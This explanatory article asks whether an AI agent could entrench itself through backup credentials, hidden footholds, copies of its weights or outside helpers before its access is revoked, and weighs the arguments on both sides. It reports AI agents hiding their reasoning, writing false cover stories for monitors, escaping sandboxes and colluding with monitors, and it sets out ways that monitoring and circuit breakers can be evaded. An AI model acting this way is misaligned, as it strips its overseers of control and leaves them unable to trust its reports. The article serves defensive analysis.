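# Could an AI system entrench itself before its access is revoked?

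## What revoking access involves, and what it means for an AI to entrench itself

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to run commands, change files, send messages and call other services. People grant it the access it needs to do this, and they can take that access back. Revocation means making a credential or permission stop working before it would have expired. Entrenchment means arranging to keep access, or to keep running, after the original access is gone.

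Suppose a company gives an agent the credentials to its cloud account (the rented computers that run the company's software) for routine maintenance, and the agent starts using them for something nobody asked for. Nothing stops it automatically, because every request it makes carries valid credentials. Someone has to notice the activity, work out that it is not legitimate, and cut the agent off. Until then, the agent keeps its access and could use the time to make sure the cut-off does not work. The dispute is over whether it could do that before being cut off.

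Whether an AI could entrench itself before its access is revoked matters a great deal in arguments about AI takeover. If people can always revoke access in time, granting it is a small risk, since the damage ends when the access does. Otherwise, a few days of access may become permanent. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a plan for handling such incidents, concentrates on cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Revoking access in time would keep an incident from reaching that point.

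The argument about revocation assumes that an AI wants to entrench itself and concerns only whether it could. The evidence for such a motive is mixed. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds to complete them. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

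### Credentials, tokens and signing keys

A credential is anything that proves to a computer system who is asking and what they may do. People are most familiar with passwords, but programs more often use keys, which are long secret strings, or tokens, which give temporary access. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes between the authority, permissions and grants that a credential can carry. An agent's authority covers all the resources it may reach and effects it may produce, while a permission covers one specific operation. A grant gives the agent part of a user's authority under stated conditions. An administrator can therefore withdraw a single permission, such as permission to delete backups, or end the whole grant.

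Large organisations usually have one central service, the identity provider, that verifies users and issues tokens other systems accept, so that each system doesn't have to keep its own list of users. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual sequence. In the company's case, the agent would request access to the file store, which would send it to the identity provider. The provider would check the agent's credentials and issue a digitally signed token naming the issuer, the holder, the service that should accept it and the period for which it is valid. The agent would then present the token to the file store, which would check the signature and grant access.

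The provider makes that signature with a signing key. Anyone who holds the key can make new tokens at will without the provider knowing. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe two such attacks. In the SolarWinds compromise, discovered in December 2020, intruders forged signed statements of identity, which got them past the extra login checks. In the other, foreign attackers used a stolen signing key to read officials' email and took more than 60,000 messages from a single agency.

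How quickly an administrator can withdraw a token depends on whether the system is stateful or stateless. In a stateful system, each service checks with a central server that the session is still valid, so an administrator can end the session everywhere from that server. In a stateless system, the token contains all the information the service needs, so the service never checks with the server. Stateless systems handle heavy traffic better, but a token may keep working after the provider has disabled its holder's account. Galluzzo and Regenscheid therefore recommend that tokens last no more than an hour. Many systems also issue a longer-lived refresh token, which the holder exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires, and the provider can refuse the exchange. Even so, one compromised identity often has many live access tokens, and Galluzzo and Regenscheid call cutting off all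 of them extremely complicated, if not technically impossible.

Practices for managing AI agents' access are still unsettled. CyberScoop reported that in 2026 several governments' cyber agencies jointly recommended giving every agent its own verified identity and short-lived credentials, and requiring a human to approve high-impact actions. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) listed how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys among its open questions.

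### The four stages of revocation latency

Revocation latency is the time from the first misuse of access until every credential and permission derived from it has stopped working. It is a sum of four parts:

*revocation latency = detection + decision + execution + completion*

Detection lasts from the first misuse until a person notices it or an alarm goes off. During the decision stage, people work out what is happening and agree to cut off the agent's access. Execution is the act of revoking access, such as pressing a "disable" button. Completion is the time the revocation takes to reach every system that accepts the credential and every further credential derived from it.

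In the Friday case, to use invented numbers, an engineer might spot the odd activity on Monday evening, 72 hours after it began. The head of security then spends two hours confirming that nobody ordered the work and that disabling the agent will not bring down the billing system. The button takes one second. Tokens the agent already holds keep working for up to another hour. The total is up to 75 hours and one second, and a faster button would save at most one second. An alarm within five minutes would cut the total to a little over three hours, two of them spent on the decision. If software also made the decision, the total would be little more than the hour for which the tokens keep working.

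So revocation can be slow even when the button is fast. Galluzzo and Regenscheid make the same point about tokens, saying that the ability to revoke them is effective only when there is also some way to detect that they are compromised. They add that in many real cases, stolen or forged tokens were discovered only by analyzing account activity and logs. The decision to revoke can also cause delay, because Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, which leaves people to argue about it during the incident.

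Completion is the easiest stage to overlook, because the administrator's screen may already show that the job is done. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides a revocation into six steps. The issuer records it, queues a notice, and gets an acknowledgement that the notice arrived; the receiver stores the notice; every gateway (a checkpoint through which an agent's requests pass) starts refusing the old authority; and no further effects occur. The researchers built a system with eight gateways and two receivers, then blocked the link between one receiver and its four gateways. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation, but the four cut-off gateways kept admitting requests, and 112 of 225 went through. The researchers had assigned 112 requests to the faulty half, so that share doesn't estimate how often such faults happen. The test does show that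 access can continue after a revocation is acknowledged. In a further trial with a live agent that chose its own next steps, the same kind of fault let through 344 requests after the revocation, and 145 of them changed files or databases. With the link intact, the gateways refused every request made after the revocation.

An agent's speed turns leftover time into leftover actions. *VERA* (2026), a paper on revocation in networks of AI agents, suggests budgeting for

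*v* × (TTL + δ)

operations on stale authority, where *v* is the number of operations per unit of time, TTL ("time to live") is the lifetime of the token and δ is the delay before news of the revocation arrives. Take a one-hour token and a one-minute delay. A person who does one thing a minute gets 61 actions out of them, and an agent that does ten things a second gets 36,600.

### Four rungs of entrenchment

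The four stages describe how long people take. In that time, an AI might entrench itself to different degrees, which are useful to sort by who has to act to undo them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades loss of control by severity and persistence. For persistence alone, four levels are enough, and an AI need not go through them in order.

The lowest level of entrenchment is persistence inside one system. The agent has a foothold, meaning a place or account from which it can still act, that is set up to survive a restart, a clean-up or the loss of the first credential. For example, the agent may have scheduled a nightly job that keeps running even after its token is revoked. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual ways of stopping an agent and what each leaves open. An acknowledged request to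 cancel a task shows only that some system accepted the request. When a program exits, its timers, queued jobs and remote tasks can remain active. Revoking a token makes it invalid, but a service may already have accepted work under it. Reversing this level of entrenchment requires eviction, which means searching the system and removing every foothold, including those nobody had noticed.

On the next rung, the agent holds a backup credential, such as a second key, token or account, so that losing the first does not matter. The administrator now has to trace what the first credential created and revoke all of it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking one credential should automatically invalidate every credential derived from it, so that the agents below lose their authority without separate instructions. Zhu and Wang point out that two departments may share one worker agent,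 in which case deleting everything downstream of the first department's credential would also destroy work that the second had properly authorised. But leaving the worker alone could allow it to keep acting on the withdrawn authority. Tracing also fails if the agent has copied a signing key, because tokens made with it may not appear in any record. The remedy then is to replace, or rotate, the key, which disrupts everyone who depends on it.

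An AI system is more entrenched if it has copied its model to machines elsewhere. The copy has to include the weights, the large files of numbers that make up a trained model, and the software to run them. If an agent copies only its instructions and notes and still calls a company's model over the internet, the company can cut it off by closing the account. With a full copy, the original owner has no credential to revoke, so someone has to find the machine and get whoever controls it to switch it off. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term "rogue replication" for agents that copy themselves, secure computing power and evade shutdown. They argue that once such agents are spreading on the open internet, no party can enforce a shutdown of all of them. Most of the controls they offer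 must be put in place by a company beforehand, such as caps on spending and on the number of agents.

The top rung consists of resources or human helpers that no administrator can withdraw, such as money in an account that nobody has tied to the AI, or a person who chooses to go on doing its errands. Undoing this rung falls to banks, courts and the police. Even ordinary business dealings can outlast a revocation. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that revocation ends an agent's actual authority but, under common law, not the authority it appears to have, known as ostensible authority. A company that has presented an AI as its representative stays bound to an outsider who deals with the AI in good faith and has not heard of the revocation. If the agent in the Friday case rented servers over the weekend from a regular supplier, the company might have to honour the deal. Reid and colleagues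 add that once a commitment or a transfer of data has crossed to another organisation, reversing it takes cooperation, a contractual dispute or the law, all of which move at human speed. A rental contract still gives the AI only a weak hold, much weaker than a willing accomplice would, because the supplier can switch the servers off when the company calls.

### When entrenchment succeeds

An AI succeeds at a given rung if it reaches the rung before revocation is complete and what it gained there survives a search by people who now know to look. Suppose the agent in the Friday case creates a second account on Saturday, and the head of security disables the first on Monday. The agent has met the timing condition. If the security team then finds the second account in the log of new accounts and deletes it, the agent has gained only a few more hours. If the team misses it among hundreds of similar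 accounts, the agent has entrenched itself.

The same example shows that the AI can prolong the revocation process. By definition, revocation is complete only when everything derived from the first credential has stopped working, so each backup the agent creates lengthens the latency, and one that nobody finds makes it unlimited. Defenders also can't always tell when they have finished. Zhu and Wang allow three verdicts on whether withdrawn authority has stopped working: yes, no and indeterminate. They hold that the verdict should be indeterminate when an outside service cannot or will not report what it has accepted.

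METR also found a difference between what AI companies' own agents could start and what they could sustain. Early in 2026, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents there could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide one of significant size from an active investigation or keep it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got inside the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology.

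## The case that an AI would entrench itself first

Several AI researchers, and the head of one of the leading AI companies, argue that a capable AI could win the race against revocation. They stress different parts of the argument, but it has five premises:

1. Software acts in seconds, while people take hours to respond.
2. Many instances of one AI can work at the same time.
3. The AI needs only one foothold to survive, while the defenders have to find them all.
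4. The defenders do not know everything the AI used a credential to create.
5. A capable AI would prepare before doing anything noticeable.

If all five are true, the AI will probably set up at least one foothold that nobody knows about before people finish revoking its original access.

### Who makes the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known version of this case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that an AI smarter than humans would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until it was too late to respond. By the time its operators noticed an escape attempt, it could already have code running elsewhere, perhaps as smaller copies on stolen computers or in a rogue state's data centre. They also doubt that companies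 would act on a warning. They write that companies have repeatedly caught AIs planning to steal their own weights and have found a reason to dismiss each incident, for example that the AI was too incompetent to succeed.

Jeffrey Ladish, the director of the safety group Palisade Research, told The Guardian in May 2026 that the world was fast approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy its weights to thousands of computers (Landymore, *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*). Palisade had just published an experiment in which models copied themselves between machines on a test network. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly replied that such networks are "like soft jelly" and that the results might look far less scary in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

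Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears something similar on a larger scale. In a September 2026 essay, which Tom's Guide quoted at length in *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a "persistent botnet", a lasting network of hijacked computers. Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that security experts doubted this was feasible.

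Some people who build these systems are worried too. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They said rapid advances had made the models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safeguards would then stop working. Sources also said the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow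 down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and their fears are about control and deception in general. They do not describe a model that kept its access after people tried to revoke it. Their accounts therefore support the premise that an AI could conceal its preparations, but contain little about backup credentials or copies.

### Speed and numbers

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects powerful AI to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At that rate, each instance of the AI could do 20 to 200 hours of human work in the two hours the head of security spent confirming the maintenance agent's misbehaviour. In the 75 hours from first misuse to completed revocation, it could do 750 to 7,500 hours of work, the upper end of which is more than three years of full-time work for a person. Amodei adds that the response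 time of the software the AI uses may slow it down. For example, a cloud service takes as long to create an account for an AI as for anyone else.

The defenders may also lose time because they have not planned a response. Guidelight AI Standards graded five AI companies on their published plans for containing an escaped model, and OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, according to *Anthropic left Opus 4.6 live after it produced banned content*, from the design company ZURB. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist, said that a company with no public plan was "winging it in response to this much faster adversary." But a company could have a good private plan, and ZURB notes that lawyers discourage specific public promises.

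The speed premise compares software with people, but an automatic rule can disable an account as quickly as an AI can create one. The AI's advantage is therefore largest where revocation waits for a person.

An AI could do more before its access is revoked by running many copies of itself in parallel. Holden Karnofsky estimated in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That estimate is for the developer, whereas an agent misusing one company's cloud account can start only as many instances as the account and the model's provider allow, and a sudden jump in the bill is one sign people notice. Still, even a few dozen instances could work on different systems at once, while a security team may have only a few people on duty.

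### One survivor is enough

An intruder that survives on even a few machines can spread again. In July 2001 Code Red, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), spread across the internet's web servers. It was programmed to stop spreading at midnight on 19 July, but *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) explains that some infected machines had inaccurate clocks, which kept the worm alive. A second outbreak began on 1 August, when the worm's programming allowed it to spread again. The same worry applies to AI. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reported that, in researchers' view, shutting down one infected computer would not be enough if the AI already had working copies elsewhere.

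A short calculation shows why the number of footholds matters. Suppose the AI sets up *n* footholds and the defenders miss each one with probability *p*. They find any given foothold with probability 1 − *p*, and they find all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one survives is therefore

*P*(at least one survives) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the defenders have a 5% chance of missing each foothold and the AI has made 20, the chance that they miss at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To bring that risk down to 5%, they would have to cut their miss rate to about 0.26% per foothold, roughly a twentieth of what it was.

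| Chance of missing each foothold | 5 footholds | 20 footholds | 100 footholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | nearly 100% |

The value of *p* depends on how well the defenders can trace what the AI did. If every new account and key appears in one complete log, *p* may be tiny. It is much higher if the AI has copied a signing key or reached a system that belongs to another company. The argument therefore needs the premise that defenders do not know everything a credential was used for.

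The formula also assumes that the misses are independent, so finding one foothold doesn't make the defenders more likely to find another. Opponents of the argument dispute this. Footholds made by one AI from one stolen credential tend to share features, such as the account that created them or the hour they appeared, and a team that finds one can search for the rest. In the extreme case, where the defenders find either all the footholds or none, the chance of survival stays at 5% however many the AI makes, and making more only gives the defenders more chances to notice something. On the other hand, an AI that knew which system nobody checks would need only one foothold there instead of 20.

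A surviving foothold is also not always useful. If the company shuts down every instance of the agent, a forgotten key helps the AI return only if something still running can use it, such as a copy of the model on another machine or a scheduled job that starts a new instance. The 64% is therefore the chance that the defenders miss something, and the AI's chance of regaining control is lower.

### What computer worms showed about reaction time

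Computer scientists studied a similar race two decades earlier, when worms began to spread faster than administrators could respond. To describe Code Red's growth, Staniford and colleagues used the equation that epidemiologists use for an infection in a fixed population:

*da*/*dt* = *K* *a*(1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, *t* is the time in hours and *K* is the number of new victims that each infected machine finds per hour at the start. The number of infections grows exponentially at first, then levels off as the worm runs out of vulnerable machines. For Code Red, *K* was about 1.8, so infections doubled roughly every 23 minutes in the early hours. The researchers assumed that infected machines picked targets at random and that nobody repaired or disconnected a machine. The curve still fitted the recorded attacks reasonably well, which suggests that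 repairs made little difference on the first day.

A worm spends most of its time infecting the first 10,000 or so machines, so preparation can make it spread much faster. The researchers simulated worms spreading among 300,000 vulnerable machines. One that searched ten times as fast as a Code Red-like worm took a little under an hour. With a list of targets drawn up beforehand and a better division of labour among the copies, the time fell to about 15 minutes. They estimated that a worm starting with a nearly complete list could infect almost every vulnerable server in under 30 seconds, too fast for people to respond. Two years later, in *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, Staniford, Moore and colleagues (2004) estimated that a worm could infect 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. By then, a real worm called Slammer had reached 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes, according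 to Wikipedia's *Warhol worm*.

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues used simulations based on the 360,000 machines Code Red infected to estimate how quickly defenders would have to react to contain such a worm. They defined reaction time as the time to detect the worm, alert every participating machine and switch on the defence. This is close to revocation latency but leaves out the time people spend deciding. They counted the worm as contained if, after 24 hours, it had infected no more than 1% of vulnerable machines in 95 of 100 runs.

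Defenders who blocked infected machines one by one had to react to each within 20 minutes. They had two hours if they instead filtered out the worm's code wherever it appeared, because what they learned from the first infection was enough to block all later ones. Faster worms left less time, and even filtering had to start within 2 minutes against a worm that probed 100 times as fast as Code Red.

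Those times assume that every machine on the internet takes part. Moore and colleagues then had only the 100 largest networks do the filtering, which covered 99.7% of the routes between vulnerable machines. A worm ten times as fast as Code Red still infected at least 18% of its targets, even when the defenders reacted in less than a second. By the time the filters came on, enough machines were infected for the worm to keep spreading over the remaining 0.3% of routes.

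These results partly apply to an AI intruder. Blocking machines one at a time resembles deleting an AI's accounts as they are found, and filtering resembles replacing a signing key, which can stop many tokens at once. This suggests that defenders gain more from a response that covers everything at once than from speeding up a piecemeal one. The uncovered 0.3% resembles any system that central identity control does not govern.

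But Moore and colleagues counted a worm as contained even if it infected 1 per cent of 360,000 machines, or 3,600. Someone worried about entrenchment would consider that many surviving footholds a disaster. Filtering also works only if all copies of the worm look alike, and an AI could vary its footholds. Moore and colleagues note that against a worm that keeps changing its form, filtering could become no better than blocking machines individually.

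Other differences favour the defenders. Code Red was about 4 kilobytes and needed only one flaw, which hundreds of thousands of servers shared. A large model's weights are millions of times bigger. O'Reilly said of Palisade's experiment that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be very noticeable. The worm models are therefore a fair guide to how fast an AI might spread keys and small programs, but a poor guide to how fast it could spread full copies of itself.

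### FlipIt, a game of secret takeovers

*FlipIt* (2013), by van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, models a long contest in which neither side sees what the other has done, whereas worm models cover a single outbreak that everyone can see. An attacker and a defender both want to control one resource, such as a password, a key or a whole network. Either can move at any time, and whoever moved last has control. A player finds out who was in control only by moving. Each player's score is the share of time they were in control, minus a penalty for each move they made.

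In the simplest version both players move at regular intervals, starting at a random moment. Let the defender move *α*₀ times a day and the attacker *α*₁ times. If the defender moves at least as often, the attacker is in control for this share of the time:

*α*₁ / (2*α*₀)

Suppose the company replaces its credentials every day and an intruder steals them once every four days. A theft happens on average halfway between two replacements, so the intruder has access for half a day out of every four, or one eighth of the time. This holds even if the company never detects a theft.

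The defender can also make the attacker give up. Suppose each move takes resources worth *k*₁ hours of control to the attacker. If the defender moves more often than once every 2*k*₁ hours, the attacker can expect less than *k*₁ hours of control between the defender's moves, so attacking isn't worthwhile. For example, if breaking in takes resources worth one hour of control, replacing the credentials at intervals shorter than two hours is enough. Van Dijk and colleagues concluded that defenders should move fast and use few resources for each move.

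This favours the defenders, but AI could reduce their advantage by making break-ins easier. If breaking in again takes an AI effort equivalent to the value of one minute of control, the defender has to act more than once every two minutes, and few companies could replace all their credentials that often. An attacker who learns when the defender last moved can also beat a regular schedule by striking immediately after each move. Van Dijk and colleagues found that the defender does better to move at random intervals. They point out that passwords give the attacker this kind of advantage, because an intruder can discover a reset by trying to log in, while the owner who resets a password does not learn whether anyone had stolen it.

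People who expect entrenchment would object most to FlipIt's rule that any move takes back the whole resource. Under that rule, a defender who moves evicts the intruder, whether or not anyone knew the intruder was there. They assume instead that replacing one credential leaves the AI holding others. Van Dijk and colleagues acknowledge that treating a whole organisation as one resource is a simplification, and suggest a variant in which a simple repair fails against a stronger attack but a full reinstallation works. In *FlipThem*, Laszka, Horvath and colleagues (2014) extended the game to several resources because real systems usually have more than one. The original result carries over to an AI only where a company can reset everything the AI has touched in one move.

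### The premise that matters most

The argument depends most on the premise that an AI would prepare before doing anything noticeable, and that nobody would detect the preparation. If the AI's first unauthorised account sets off an alarm and someone acts on it within minutes, the AI has few footholds and the defenders know which credential to trace. If nobody notices for months, it hardly needs speed or numbers, since one new foothold a week would give it 20 in under five months. Staniford and colleagues warned of both fast worms and a slow one that would spread only through ordinary traffic between machines. They argued that the slow worm could take over 10 million machines without producing unusual traffic patterns.

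An agent with legitimate access may be able to prepare more easily than a worm could. The maintenance agent's job could include creating accounts and keys, so one extra account might look like routine work. But the agent would be creating that account on a computer somebody else controls. A false cover story could mislead the people reading the model's reasoning, but the cloud provider's log would still list the account. Mills's sources describe models hiding their reasoning. To entrench itself, an AI would also have to hide its actions or act where nobody checks the logs.

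## The case that defenders would catch it first

Many security specialists expect defenders to catch an AI before it can entrench itself, because it would have to do many unusual things on other people's computers, which keep records of activity. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes two readings of the events of summer 2026, when AI agents under test broke into outside systems. People in AI safety largely saw agents with the wrong goals and expected worse as agents learned to reason covertly, while security practitioners largely saw companies that had skipped basic precautions.

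The case for the defenders also has five premises. Entrenchment takes many actions, and each one leaves a trace that someone could see. Monitoring software works as fast as the AI does. One central service can disable thousands of credentials at once. The AI runs on hardware that others own and can switch off. The first AIs to try will be clumsy, and their failures will lead defenders to tighten controls before a more capable AI tries.

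### More footholds make more noise

Every foothold takes work. The maintenance agent would have to explore a system, find an account or key it could use, create something new with it and check that the result works. Suppose this takes 50 actions per foothold, and each action has a small chance *q* of triggering an effective response, meaning one that cuts the agent off. The chance that *m* actions all go unanswered is

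*P*(no response) = (1 − *q*)ᵐ

If *q* is 0.1%, an agent that builds 20 footholds in 1,000 actions has a 37% chance of finishing undisturbed. For 100 footholds and 5,000 actions, the chance is under 1%. Building 100 footholds instead of 20 helped the AI in the survival formula because defenders had more to find, but the extra actions also make it almost certain that defenders start looking before it finishes.

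| Chance that one action triggers an effective response | 100 actions go unanswered | 1,000 actions go unanswered | 5,000 actions go unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | under 1% |
| 1% | 37% | under 0.01% | almost never |

Once the defenders are looking, the AI's chance of survival depends heavily on whether finding one foothold leads them to others. The survival formula applies only if it does not, but footholds made by one method tend to be found together. If finding any foothold exposes the rest, the AI survives only if the team misses all of them, which has probability *p*ⁿ, where *p* is again the chance of missing each foothold and *n* is the number of footholds. Even a careless team with a 50% chance of missing each foothold would miss all of 5 only 3% of the time, and all of 20 about once in a million. Real investigations fall somewhere between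 the two formulas. An AI could make its footholds harder to connect by using a different method for each, but then it would have to get many methods right instead of one.

The noise formula also assumes independence, and this assumption favours the defenders. If nobody monitors a system, the thousandth action there is as safe for the agent as the first. If there is a 20% chance that everything the agent needs is on systems nobody monitors, its chance of going unanswered never falls below 20%, however many actions it takes.

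The Hugging Face intrusion gives a rough idea of what *q* can be in practice. Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach*, published by a company that sells detection software, counts about 17,600 reconstructed actions between 9 and 13 July 2026. If each had carried an independent 0.1% chance of ending the intrusion, the odds against it lasting that long would have been about 44 million to one. One effective response in 17,600 actions fits a *q* of roughly 0.006%. At that rate, there would be a 75% chance of no effective response to 5,000 actions. The record also fits a higher *q* with long stretches when nobody was watching. One case cannot establish the number, but 0.1% looks too high for a company that has not prepared. Elastic Security Labs adds that its existing detection rules cover several stages of the attack, so a company that had switched such rules on might have done better.

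### METR's study of four AI companies

The most direct evidence on whether AI agents can escape notice comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their internal models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) and to non-public information about the models' capabilities and how the companies used and monitored them. METR then assessed whether agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, and how well it would hold up against security measures of varying strength.

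For a small deployment, the agents plausibly had all three. In such a deployment, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes it in *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an agent could take roughly as much computing power as the employee it worked for could use, set up machines to run more agents, and hide this from casual oversight.

Keeping the deployment going was much harder. An agent would have to keep its credentials valid, create backups and communicate with them, without leaving anything suspicious in cloud logs, billing records or network monitoring. If someone then investigated, one inconsistency among those records could expose the whole deployment. METR concluded that the agents could not have withstood a high-priority effort to shut them down.

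As part of the study, the METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model. Rein disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, and found that they did not cover some of the computing jobs an agent could start. Yet Rein estimated that the company would catch a misaligned model within a few days, or at most weeks, because the model would need many actions to achieve anything meaningful. Anthropic could then find and undo most of what the model had done. The estimate illustrates the noise argument, since the monitors might well miss any one action but were unlikely to miss all of them.

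80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic's best internal models also did little better than chance at telling which strategies would get past the monitoring. Rein had drawn up 16 that would work and 16 that would not.

METR adds that if the monitors had been able to read Rein's notes, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. An AI would have trouble doing without such notes, because the most capable model at each company could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. That protection may be weakening, since the insiders who spoke to Mills in autumn 2026 described newer models that sometimes hid their reasoning entirely.

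METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges the exercise's limits. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, and METR let companies redact details. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

A more serious limit is the age of METR's finding. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* quotes METR's warning that rogue deployments would soon become more robust "absent stronger alignment, security, and monitoring". METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026, but does not appear to have published a second one by early December. Its November study covered only Anthropic and estimated how much AI was speeding up research there. The main estimate, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential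 RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At that pace, a finding from February is weak evidence of what agents can do in December.

### Monitoring at machine speed

Defenders can automate their response too. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that people are slow but argued that this rarely matters. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they wrote that people build narrow automated tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole system.

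One such tool is a circuit breaker, which automatically stops an operation when it crosses a preset safety threshold. For example, the company could set the maintenance agent's credentials to stop working as soon as it creates more than two accounts in an hour. Some maintenance would be delayed until the head of security decided on Monday whether to restore the credentials, but the agent could not keep using them over the weekend.

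Detection can already be quick. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case in which an OpenAI agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. Faster detection could have shortened the run by at most 15 minutes, whereas a circuit breaker triggered by the flag could have cut nearly all the time that followed.

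However, a circuit breaker with a threshold low enough to stop a careful agent will also stop agents doing legitimate work, and employees will ask for exceptions. If the threshold is high, an agent that knows the limit can stay just below it. In the example, two accounts an hour would still give the agent 48 in a day.

Companies also mostly use their own models to monitor their own models, so a monitor might collude with the agent it is watching and not report its misbehaviour. A company can test for this by staging misbehaviour and checking whether the monitor flags it. According to 80,000 Hours, companies were not yet running such tests at scale in May 2026, because they mostly did not consider collusion a problem.

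### One switch for many credentials

Central identity control gives defenders an advantage of scale. The maintenance agent has to make 1,000 requests to create 1,000 tokens from one account, but an administrator can stop it from renewing any of them by disabling that account. Short-lived tokens then expire by themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend the security principle of least privilege, which gives each user only the access that a task requires. An agent without permission to create accounts can't create a backup account, however fast it works. They also suggest designing systems so that people can reverse an agent's changes.

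Many companies do not follow this advice. 80,000 Hours says that most technology company employees who use AI agents let the agents inherit all of their permissions, because an agent that keeps stopping to ask gets less done. The maintenance agent might therefore have access to much more than the systems it maintains.

The switch also works only on credentials that the administrator can trace. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents in tests have already acquired and used credentials, tokens and accounts unknown to their operators. A key that the agent found in someone else's files may still work after its original account is disabled.

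A company can test its shutdown switch for AI agents by using it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill, in which the company orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access and that nothing is still running. The drill should include agents working together, since tests of single agents can miss what several can do as a group.

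### Hardware that belongs to someone else

An AI also needs somewhere to run. In October 2024, when AI agents were far less capable, the security researcher Chris Rohlf argued in *AI Replication* that an AI trying to copy itself would have to pay for or steal processors, storage and memory. Large models run on specialised chips, so most computers on the internet would be little use. An AI could earn money through crime, but that would attract the police and security researchers. To steal computing power, it would have to break into systems whose inner workings it usually could not study beforehand.

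Rohlf also looked at why large computer worm outbreaks became less common after the early years of the internet. Companies repaired flaws sooner, machines became more varied, and defenders organised to neutralise outbreaks as they happened. Attackers also began to prefer stealth, because a worm's repeated patterns were easy to detect and a good software flaw was worth more for spying or extortion. Rohlf concluded that the likelihood of an AI replicating autonomously was "extremely low" in the short to medium term.

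Part of this argument is out of date. In 2024, Rohlf wrote that no existing model could do the sophisticated, real-time hacking required. Elastic Security Labs recounts that by July 2026, OpenAI's models had found and used a previously unknown flaw to get out of their test environment. Rohlf did correctly identify an agent's escape from its own sandbox (the sealed environment in which it runs) as the more tangible short-term concern.

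The point about money is not very strong, because Rohlf himself estimates that a single reward for reporting a software flaw could pay for several months of computing.

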